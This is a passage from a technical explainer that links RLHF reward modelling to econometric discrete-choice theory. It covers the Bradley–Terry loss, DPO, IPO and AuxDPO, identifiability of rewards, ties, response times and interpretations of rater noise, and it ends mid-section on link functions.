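The route from robots to language models is much easier to document, because some of the same people worked on both. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, also worked on the first large experiment with text, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise articles.

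Their raters chose the best of four texts rather than the better of two, which made better use of the time spent reading the prompt. The formula was the logit for four options. If the texts have rewards of 1.2, 0.2, 0 and −0.5, the first has a 54% chance of being chosen. After training on 5,000 such choices, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time in both styles. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way choices, where random guessing would give 25%.

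Ziegler and colleagues also tried a simulated rater, as in the work on robots. It always chose the text that a product-review classifier scored as more positive. Training the language model on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices raised the classifier's score for its text nearly as much as training on the score directly.

The next project, on summaries of Reddit posts, went back to comparing pairs. Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model so that the difference between two summaries' rewards predicts the log odds that the first is better, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They name another predecessor of this approach, a field called *learning to rank*, which had used people's clicks to improve the order of search results.

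Ouyang and colleagues then created InstructGPT by applying the method to GPT-3 and to the much broader range of requests that users were sending to OpenAI. They had raters rank up to nine answers at a time and split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but the eight pairs of neighbours determine the other 28. If the rater puts A above B and B above C, for example, A must also be above C. A formula that multiplies 36 probabilities as if they were separate judgements therefore overstates how much the rater has revealed.

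### The loss function

A training algorithm needs a *loss*, a number that it tries to make as small as possible. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss in Stiennon and colleagues is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the output of the reward model and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The algorithm averages this over all comparisons.

This is maximum-likelihood estimation for a logit with two options. The model gives each recorded choice a probability of σ(d), where d is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the other. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these values. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns maximisation into minimisation. A transport planner who fits a logit to choices between bus and car maximises the same likelihood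 function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

The reward model resembles McFadden's model in its structure as well as its likelihood. Stiennon and colleagues built it by adding a final layer to a language model that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal features. If those features were fixed, fitting the weights would be the same as estimating McFadden's conditional logit, with the features in place of the fare and the time on board. In practice, training adjusts the features as well.

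Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, the probability of the rater's choice is 0.731, and the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. To see how training changes these scores, we need the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each score:

change in loss per point added to the chosen answer = −(1 − σ(d)) = −0.269

change in loss per point added to the rejected answer = 1 − σ(d) = 0.269

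The algorithm moves each score against its gradient. With a step size of 0.5, the chosen answer's score rises to 1.33 and the rejected one's falls to 0.07. The probability of the rater's choice is now 0.781 and the loss is 0.248. In a real reward model, the algorithm changes the model's parameters instead of the scores directly, so the scores of similar answers move too.

The size of the push depends on how surprising the choice was:

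| Reward of chosen answer minus rejected | Probability of the choice | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

The push is nearly twice as large when the reward model is confident and the rater disagrees as it is when the two scores are close, so wrongly recorded clicks have a strong influence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the push as largest when the scores are close, but that is true only among pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly.

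Suppose 100 raters judge the same pair of answers and 73 prefer the first. When the gap between the two scores is about 1, each of those 73 judgments pushes the scores apart by 0.27, and each of the other 27 pushes them together by 0.73. Both totals are about 19.7, so the pushes balance and the fitting stops, with the predicted frequency equal to the observed one. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning stops under the same condition, except that it matches the average features of a route instead of the frequency of a choice.

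### DPO and its second logit

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It avoids the separate reward model because they worked out in advance what training against the reward would produce. The Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models* and Zeng and colleagues both give the derivation.

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. RLHF looks for the π that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

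(sum of π(y)·r(y) over every answer y) − τ × (sum of π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over every answer y)

As in the entropy derivation of the logit, the rate of change at the maximum must be the same for every answer:

r(y) − τ·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − τ = constant

Solving for π(y) gives the best possible model, π*:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(k)·exp(r(k)/τ) over every possible answer k.

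This is also a logit, in which the systematic utility of an answer is r(y)/τ + ln π₀(y) and 1/τ takes the place of the rationality coefficient. The first logit, in the loss function, comes from the assumption that people choose between two answers with some noise. The second follows from the developers' decision to penalise the language model with the KL divergence, and it covers every answer the model could write. Zeng and colleagues connect the first with random utility and the second with perturbed utility.

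The two can be far apart. Suppose there are only two possible emails, and the starting model writes the polite one 20% of the time and the curt one 80%. The polite email's reward is 1 point higher, so raters prefer it 73% of the time. With τ at 0.5, the best model writes the polite email 65% of the time. With τ at 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, although the raters and rewards are the same.

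The next step of the derivation turns the formula around to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = τ·ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ·ln Z

Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every text the model could produce. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from another:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = τ·ln(π*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − τ·ln(π*(y₂)/π₀(y₂))

The first logit needs nothing more than this difference. Putting it into the loss function, with the model being trained in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

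loss = −ln σ(τ·ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − τ·ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)))

In the example, suppose training has raised the probability of the polite email from 20% to 30%. The implied reward difference is 0.5 × (ln 1.5 − ln 0.875) = 0.27, which predicts that raters choose the polite email 57% of the time. They actually choose it 73% of the time, so training continues. It stops when the model writes the polite email 65% of the time, because the implied difference is then 1. RLHF would have reached the same model.

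The two logits don't depend on each other. A developer who thought that raters' noise was normally distributed could replace σ with the normal cumulative distribution function and change only the last line. Replacing the KL divergence with another penalty would change the earlier lines but not the assumption about raters.

The derivation also assumes that the language model can represent any set of probabilities and that there are enough comparisons to determine the differences. Ideally, the answers that raters compare come from the starting model. For public datasets whose original model is unavailable, the DPO paper recommends first training a substitute to imitate the preferred answers and using it as π₀.

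### How much current training uses this loss

The Bradley–Terry loss is still the normal choice in published research. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for training reward models on pairs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) presents it as the standard. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which studies how to stop reward models from relying on superficial features of the text, trains them on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons, with the same loss that Stiennon and colleagues used.

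Preference labels no longer come only from human raters; *From Approximation to Emergence* also lists AI feedback and automatic checks as sources. It warns that using the logit model does not imply that human values are literally scalar or logistic, and says the model is appealing because it gives a simple loss.

Training for mathematics and programming often needs no comparisons, because a program can check whether an answer is right. Zeng and colleagues describe an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has worked well for such tasks. GRPO scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same prompt. It can do without an estimated reward model, in which case the first logit is not used. The version Zeng and colleagues describe still includes the KL penalty, which produces the second logit.

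The Bradley–Terry model has been used even where programs can be marked pass or fail, because such a mark can't distinguish between two programs that both pass. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes several attempts by a software-writing agent, groups them by outcome, compares attempts within each group, and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. It pairs the attempts in rounds, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, so that eight attempts need 20 comparisons instead of 28.

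These sources are all research papers or textbooks, so they show what researchers treat as standard. They are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, whose developers may combine this loss with automatic checks and other rewards in proportions not reported in the research literature.

### What the two fields share

RLHF and econometrics have the likelihood in common. Most of what economists do before and after maximising it has no counterpart in RLHF.

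Economists begin with measured attributes. If a minute of travel lowers a commuter's utility by 0.05 and a dollar of fare lowers it by 0.25, saving a minute is worth 20 cents to her, and a planner can use that figure to decide whether a faster train is worth building. The features inside a reward model have no such units, so nobody can use them to calculate how much courtesy raters would give up for one more correct fact.

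Economists also report standard errors, which indicate how much an estimate might change with a different sample, and test whether the logit's restrictions hold in their data. A reward model usually returns a score such as 1.2 with no indication of whether 0.8 would have fitted as well. Christiano and colleagues used a rough substitute for standard errors in their 2017 work on robots. They trained several reward networks on different samples of the comparisons and asked raters about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops formal statistical inference for both fields together and warns that a wrongly specified model can invalidate the results.

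Economics and reinforcement learning differ most fundamentally in what they use the estimates for. Rawat contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where the aim is to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, where the aim is to act in it. Rawat and Rust give an example of each. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish households want from cars to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars and raised the tax on petrol. They concluded that most citizens would be better off, the state would collect more revenue from cars, and emissions would fall. Google used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to estimate a reward with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

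Google could check its reward by looking at the routes it produced. The Danish economists couldn't check their predictions against results, because Denmark had never tried anything like the taxes they were studying. Their conclusion that people would be better off depends on the estimated utilities being a fair measure of what people value. A developer who uses a reward model only to produce answers that raters like can ask raters whether it worked. But if the developer treats a higher reward as evidence that users are better off, they are making the same kind of claim as the economists, usually without the tests the economists ran.

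## What can comparisons reveal about a reward, and what can they not?

Before economists ask whether an estimated utility measures what people value, they ask whether the data could determine it. They call a quantity *identified* if an unlimited amount of data would leave only one possible value for it. More comparisons reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but they cannot determine a quantity that is not identified, because different values of it predict exactly the same choices.

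### The zero point and the unit

Scores of 1.2 for the polite email and 0.2 for the curt one give the polite email a predicted 73% chance of winning a comparison. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* states more generally that adding the same amount to every response's score for a given prompt leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The amount can differ between prompts, such as 100 for one and −7 for another.

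Scores for different prompts can't be compared without a further assumption. If an email scores 1.2 and an answer to a tax question scores 3.4, we can't conclude that the tax answer is better. The same network produces both scores, but training on comparisons within each prompt doesn't determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to the other's.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't reveal a constant added to all of their rewards. Not knowing this constant does no harm when developers train a language model against the reward with a KL penalty. In the formula for the best model, adding the constant multiplies the numerator and the normalizer Z by the same factor, which cancels. The unknown constant does cause trouble if a developer discards all training examples that score below zero, or looks for the topics with the lowest scores to find where the model is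 weak.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, suggest asking raters to compare answers to different prompts. If a rater can judge whether an email answers its prompt better than a piece of tax advice answers its own, the comparison links the reward levels of the two prompts. In their experiments this produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were of similar quality. But the raters were reward models, which already score answers to all prompts on one scale, so the results don't show whether people have such a scale.

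Comparisons don't identify the unit of reward either. A 1-point gap with β at 1 gives the same choice probability, 73%, as a 2-point gap with β at 0.5. Only the product of β and the gap affects the choices, so developers set β to 1, which makes the raters' noise the unit of measurement. One point is then the gap at which raters choose the better answer at odds of 2.7 to 1.

The choice of unit matters because the KL weight τ is measured in the same unit. Suppose a careful group of raters and a hurried group have identical tastes, but the careful group's β is twice as high. The hurried group chooses the polite email 73% of the time, and the careful group 88%. A developer who sets β to 1 for both will fit a reward gap of 1 to the hurried group's choices and 2 to the careful group's. If the starting model writes the polite email 20% of the time and τ is 0.5, the trained model will write it 65%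 of the time with the hurried group's reward and 93% with the careful group's. Doubling τ for the careful group's reward would remove the difference. But this doesn't work when careful raters judge medical answers and hurried raters judge emails, because a single τ covers both.

### How single clicks become a gap

We infer the size of a reward gap from choice frequencies using the link function, so a wrong link function would give the wrong size. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, choices with logit noise reveal more about a reward than noiseless choices, which reveal only the order of the options. The result requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form.

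Their proof assumes that raters judge every pair many times, but developers collect preference data very differently. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public arena where users compare chatbots. There, 130 chatbots had each taken part in about 26,000 comparisons, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. A typical reward-modelling dataset has N answers and N/2 comparisons, so each answer appears once. To estimate a separate score for each answer, the number of comparisons would have to grow at least as fast as N·log N.

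The network gets around this by inferring frequencies from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that it can recover the true rewards, up to a constant, if rewards vary smoothly with the features of the text and there are enough comparisons. However, the same error in a choice probability causes a larger error in the estimated reward gap when the probability is close to 0 or 1. If the network's estimate is wrong by one percentage point near 50%, the gap is wrong by 0.04. If it estimates 99% when the true probability is 98%, the gap is wrong by 0.70. Comparisons between answers of similar quality are therefore the most useful for measuring gaps, and lopsided ones provide little information about a gap's size.

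### When everyone prefers the same answer

In the extreme case, every recorded choice between two answers goes to answer A. The loss per choice then always falls as the reward gap grows, from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

Unanimous judgments are common in practice. If only one rater has judged a pair, the result is always unanimous. Even if 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose it about half the time.

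*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when A's reward exceeds B's by an infinite amount, the best model under DPO never writes B, however large the weight τ on the KL penalty. When developers train a separate reward model, they regularise it in practice, which keeps its scores finite and offers some protection. DPO loses that protection because it has no separate reward model.

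Their remedy is *identity preference optimization* (IPO), which drops the log odds and uses the choice probability itself as the value to maximise. The value of an answer is the probability that it beats an answer drawn at random from the model that supplied the comparisons. This can't exceed 1, so no answer can be infinitely better than another. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, let

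h = ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))

This measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. The DPO loss, −ln σ(τ·h), falls for as long as h grows. The IPO loss is

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

which is lowest when h equals 1/(2τ) and rises again beyond that.

Take a starting model that writes A and B equally often, and raters who always prefer A. A random draw is A half the time, and counting a draw against itself as half a win gives A a value of 0.75 and B a value of 0.25. The best model under IPO writes A with probability σ(0.5/τ):

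| KL weight τ | Probability of A under DPO | Probability of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern in experiments that involved no language model. They trained tiny models on three possible answers, with one comparison for each pair. DPO always converged on the answer that had won both its comparisons, while IPO stayed near the starting model when τ was high.

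IPO uses how often A wins in place of how much better A is, so it doesn't reveal the true size of the gap. Raising a choice probability from 50% to 60% then counts as much as raising it from 90% to 100%. Under the log odds, going from 95% to 98% counts about as much as going from 50% to 73%. Comparisons can't show which scale is right, because that depends on what the developer wants.

A drawback of the fixed target is that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still favour the worse answer, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. If the starting model writes the polite email 20% of the time and the curt one 80%, and τ is 0.5, the loss reaches zero when the polite email's share is only 40%. Later work has extended IPO, for example to training under constraints in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*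 (2025).

### When the order is enough

Gaps between rewards are hard to measure, but Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often has to get only the order right, a property they call *order consistency*. For example, if a reward model is used to pick the highest-scoring of 500 answers to a prompt, any change to the scores that preserves their order would select the same answer.

This allows simpler methods than the logit for pairs. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and they used the classifier's log odds as the reward. In more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and simulated raters, they compared this method with the Bradley–Terry model by using each to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifier generally did better, and its performance fell less as the raters' error rate rose,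 but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Picking the best of 500 uses only the order of the rewards, so the experiment did not test how accurately either method measures the gaps between them.

Developers need to know the sizes of the gaps between rewards when a gain on one prompt comes with a loss on another. Suppose a change in style raises the reward of a model's emails from 0 to 1 and lowers that of its recipes from 3 to 2.5. The average reward rises by 0.25, so training would favor the change. Now replace every reward r with exp(r), which keeps all answers in the same order. The reward for emails now rises by 1.7 and the reward for recipes falls by 7.9, so training would discourage the change because it lowers the average.

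With a KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter, even on a single prompt. If the starting model writes three drafts with rewards 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and τ is 1, the best model writes the top draft 67% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0, 1 and 10 preserves their order, but the best model now writes the top draft more than 99.9% of the time. The order of rewards is therefore enough for choosing among finished answers, but the usual form of RLHF also depends on the gaps.

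### Which ambiguities leave the best behaviour unchanged

When an agent acts in many steps, as a robot does, there are more ways to change a reward without changing the behaviour it favours. One is to give the robot 5 extra points for entering a corridor and take them back when it leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. The total changes only by an amount that depends on where the robot starts, so the best route stays the same. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such changes, called *potential shaping*, never alter the best policy, or rule for choosing actions. If there is no KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

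Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward would leave different kinds of data unchanged, and which of those changes matter for a given use. If raters compare clips of any length with logit noise and a known β, unlimited data determine the reward of every possible step. This includes the reward's zero point, because raters can compare a clip with an empty one, whose total reward is zero. If raters see only complete runs from the start, their comparisons can't reveal potential shaping, but shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Noiseless comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results, because a ranking of runs doesn't determine whether a risk is worth taking.

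Ambiguity about a reward can be harmless in one environment but matter in another. For example, a cup in a simulator might stay upright half the time when a robot pushes it. A reward of +1 for staying upright and −1 for falling then averages zero, the same as a reward of 0 for both outcomes. Someone who only sees which actions an expert takes in the simulator cannot tell these rewards apart. If the real cup falls nine times in ten, the averages become −0.8 and 0, and the best action may differ between the two rewards. Comparing clips of the two outcomes would have revealed the difference.

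These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. Skalse and colleagues note that the model is unlikely to match real data perfectly.

### When the language model cannot fit the reward

DPO adds another difficulty because its derivation assumes that the language model can represent any set of probabilities. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) confirms that DPO and RLHF have the same solution when both the reward model and the language model are flexible enough. But real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others.

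*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with three answers. Let A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter, θ, and produces the answers with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, respectively. At the start θ is 0 and all three are equally likely, so the average reward is 1. The model can make A more likely only by making B less likely.

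If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and A wins 73% of them, DPO raises θ to match that figure. With τ at 1, θ also ends up at 1. The model then writes A 67% of the time, B 9% and C 24%, and its average reward falls to 0.85. The raters made no unusual errors, and more data of the same kind would not help. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ, and the model would have written B about 66% of the time, for an average reward of 1.42.

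If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have made B more likely. The outcome therefore depends on which pairs the developers showed to raters. If the model could represent the true reward, the mix of pairs would affect only how quickly the estimates became accurate.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of every answer in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that would not change the model RLHF produces. In the example, the numbers let the training algorithm fit the preference for A over C without making B less likely.

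Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, before preference training. After training on a separate set of general comparisons, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. These results fit the researchers' diagnosis but don't prove it, because the extra numbers in AuxDPO might also help in other ways, such as by reducing the effect of wrong labels. The mathematical analysis covers only models that stay close to their starting point during training.

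### Ties, degrees of preference and gambles

Letting raters call ties is informative because a single tie suggests that the gap in reward is small. A forced choice does not provide this information, since a single win is compatible with a gap of any size. Decades ago, statisticians proposed two ways of adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model.

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper (1967) assumed that a rater names a winner only when the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold, α:

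P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With a gap of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 18% of the time, and they tie 20% of the time.

Roger Davidson (1970) started from Luce's axiom instead. He weighted A and B by their strengths, s(A) and s(B), and a tie by ν·√(s(A)·s(B)), where ν sets how common ties are. With the same gap of 1 and ν at 0.5, A wins 60% of the time, B wins 22% and 18% are ties. The odds of A against B are 2.7 to 1, the same as without ties. In Rao and Kupper's model they are 3.4 to 1. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which builds both models into DPO, notes that this change in the odds breaks Luce's axiom.

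The difference matters when developers throw ties away. The remaining choices still give the correct gap of 1 if Davidson's model is right, but they give 1.23 if Rao and Kupper's is. Counting a tie as half a vote for each side, as the 2017 work on robots did, gives 0.94. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also finds that ignoring ties biases the measured strength of preference, and it proposes a correction but leaves the use of human-labelled ties to future work.

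Developers can also ask raters how much better an answer is. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Rao and Kupper's model as an ordered logit, which uses cutpoints to divide a continuous scale into categories. More cutpoints would allow labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Developers would then have to estimate the gaps between cutpoints, and one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis note in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) that ratings and confidence scores also take more effort from raters.

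Another option is to ask about gambles. Suppose a rater is indifferent between a passable email for certain and a coin toss between an excellent email and a useless one. If the rater cares about average reward, the passable email's reward must be halfway between those of the other two. Skalse and colleagues show that enough choices of this kind determine the totals up to a zero point and a unit. The method doesn't rely on noise in the choices, but it does rely on people weighing probabilities correctly.

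### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. Psychologists explain this with the *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed v, equal to the difference in reward, and jitters at random. The person chooses one option if the total reaches +b first and the other if it reaches −b first. A more cautious person has a higher b.

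Ignoring the time taken, the probability of choosing the better option is σ(2bv), which is the logit again. The average time is b·tanh(bv)/v, or b² if the options are equally good. With b at 1, the predictions are:

| Difference in reward | Better option wins | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

A hundred clicks would almost never be enough to distinguish a difference of 3 from one of 6, because nearly all would go to the same option in either case. But the decision times differ by a factor of two. This is why *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong, which is where fitted differences are least reliable.

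In this model, if we score a choice as +1 or −1 and set b to 1, the difference in reward equals the average choice divided by the average time. Sawarni and colleagues use this to design a loss function in which small errors in the estimated time have little effect on the estimated reward. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, they prove that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly.

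The method estimated rewards more accurately than choices alone did, both on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 generated images. But the choices and response times were simulated with the drift-diffusion model, even for the images. The results therefore show that the method works if people behave like the model, but not whether they do.

Response times can also separate the strength of a preference (v) from a rater's caution (the boundary, b). A person with b = 1 and v = 1 chooses the better option 88% of the time, as does one with b = 2 and v = 0.5, but the second takes four times as long on average. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices alone can't separate the two quantities but choices with response times can. They estimate the boundary from the fastest responses,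 which depend very little on v. Reward is then measured in units of the jitter, which the model sets to 1. The method assumes that all raters share one boundary.

Echenique and colleagues used human response times to estimate a group's average preference from anonymous choices. Their data came from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction. The estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so response times slightly improved an already close match. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so the experiment doesn't test whether response times recover the size of a preference in real people.

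*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion for models that adapt to a new rater from a few examples. Choices alone are not enough for these models to adapt to every possible rater, but adding response times removes this limitation.

Applying this to language models would first require new data, because the standard preference datasets do not record response times. Text also makes the times harder to interpret. A rater who takes two minutes to compare two long answers may spend most of that time reading, but the drift-diffusion model describes only the time spent deciding. Sawarni and colleagues subtract an allowance for the time spent taking in the options. They treat this allowance as known in their main analysis, but acknowledge that for language it may depend on the text.

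## What does the noise stand for, and does its distribution matter?

In the drift-diffusion model, the noise arises within one person, as the evidence for each option fluctuates while they decide. Random utility theory does not require this, and researchers have interpreted the random part of utility in several ways. The interpretation does not change how developers fit a reward, but it does affect how they should use the fitted reward.

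Suppose 100 raters compare two drafts of an email to a professor, one formal and one casual, and 70 choose the formal one. The logit model gives a reward gap of ln(70/30) = 0.85 in favour of the formal draft, regardless of why the other 30 chose the casual one.

### Four readings of a 70/30 split

McFadden's noise term covers whatever the analyst has failed to record. For example, the prompt may leave out whether the student knows the professor. If 70 raters pictured a stranger and 30 pictured a friendly supervisor, all 100 might still agree on which draft suits a stranger and which suits a supervisor. If so, the developer should collect more detail, for example by adding the missing fact to the prompt. Raters would then agree unanimously on each version of the prompt instead of splitting 70/30.

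The 30 raters may instead have different tastes. In an article for Access Magazine, McFadden traces choice probabilities to a distribution of tastes, with a tipping point at which people switch from one option to another. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) divides utility into a public part that everyone shares and a private part unique to each person. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of dinner recipes, where each recipe has a basic appeal and each person adds a bonus of their own. On this reading, no rater has made an error, so a developer who wants to serve everyone should reflect the split by offering both styles or learning which users prefer which.

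If the Gumbel term represents taste, a person's tastes for different answers are independent. Knowing that someone likes one casual email would not help us predict whether they will like the next. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) avoids this by giving each rater their own systematic utility and adding Gumbel noise to it. The group's choices then follow a *mixed logit*, an average of logits over people whose systematic utilities differ.

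In Thurstone's experiments the noise was variation in a single listener's judgments. A rater might likewise lean towards the formal draft on Monday and the casual one on Tuesday. If all 100 raters share the same values but perceive the drafts imprecisely, the majority is the best guide to which draft is better, and the model should write the formal one. The size of the minority is also useful, because it shows how close the drafts are.

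Finally, the 30 choices may be mistakes. Suppose 60 raters clicked without reading and split evenly, while the 40 who read the drafts all chose the formal one. The total is again 70 to 30. The developer should correct this error, either by removing the careless raters or by allowing for random clicks in the formula, as the 2017 work on robots did. The corrected split is 40 to 0, so the real gap may be much larger than 0.85.

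Asking the same people again can help separate settled tastes from carelessness and imprecise perception. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should run such checks before combining people's answers. They accept that someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, but point out that random utility models do not distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose choices depend on the wording or the order of the answers.

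They propose a different remedy for each kind of response:

- If the rater has no real opinion, exclude the response or give it less weight.
- If the rater forms a preference on the spot, improve the way the question is asked and interpret the response with caution.
- If the response reflects a faulty measurement, fix the task or screen the raters.
- If the preference is genuine, train on it, with methods that allow for disagreement.

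Repeating the question does not reveal every problem. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers to a question the developer did not intend to ask.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Treating inconsistency as error can therefore change the results substantially. The new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, though, because inconsistent raters may also hold different values from the rest.

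### Reward as the log of a preference distribution

On another reading, the rater wants the split itself. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that a rater has an implicit probability distribution p over answers and chooses between any two in proportion to their probabilities. This is Luce's formula, with p as the strength. They prove that fitting the usual loss to enough of these choices gives a reward equal to ln p plus a constant. If p is 0.7 for the formal draft and 0.3 for the casual one, the gap is 0.85, as before. But if p is the ideal, the model should write the casual draft 30% of the time instead of always writing the formal one.

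Whether training achieves this depends on the KL weight τ and the starting model π₀. For a rater who follows Luce's rule, DPO produces a model that writes each answer with probability proportional to π₀(y)·p(y)^(1/τ). If the starting model writes both drafts equally often and τ is 1, the trained model reproduces the 70/30 split. With τ at 0.1, it writes the formal draft more than 99.9% of the time. If the starting model writes the casual draft 80% of the time and τ is 1, the trained model writes the formal one only 37% of the time.

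This reading works poorly when texts differ in length. A language model multiplies the probabilities of a sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words) to get the probability of the sentence, so any particular long sentence is very improbable, even under a model that writes only long sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated rater. Under Luce's rule, it chose short sentences over long ones 97% of the time. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, the figure fell to 5%. So if p is a distribution over whole texts, a rater who likes long answers can end up voting for short ones under Luce's rule.

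The reading also assumes that the choices come from a single distribution. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people, one who likes hot coffee and one who likes iced coffee, and pooled their choices without recording who made them. The resulting model served lukewarm coffee. To see why, suppose the first person's distribution is 90% hot, 9% lukewarm and 1% iced, and the second person's is the reverse. Hot coffee beats lukewarm 91% of the time with the first person and 10% of the time with the second, or about 50% on average. Iced coffee also beats lukewarm about 50% of the time. A single reward therefore rates all three drinks about equally, and a model that copies it serves lukewarm coffee about a third of the time.

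### How the link function changes the gaps

So far the link function has been the logistic curve. Zhang and Ying list several others that researchers have used, each from a different assumption about the noise. Suppose raters prefer the better answer 73% of the time in one comparison and 99% of the time in another. The size of the two gaps depends on the link:

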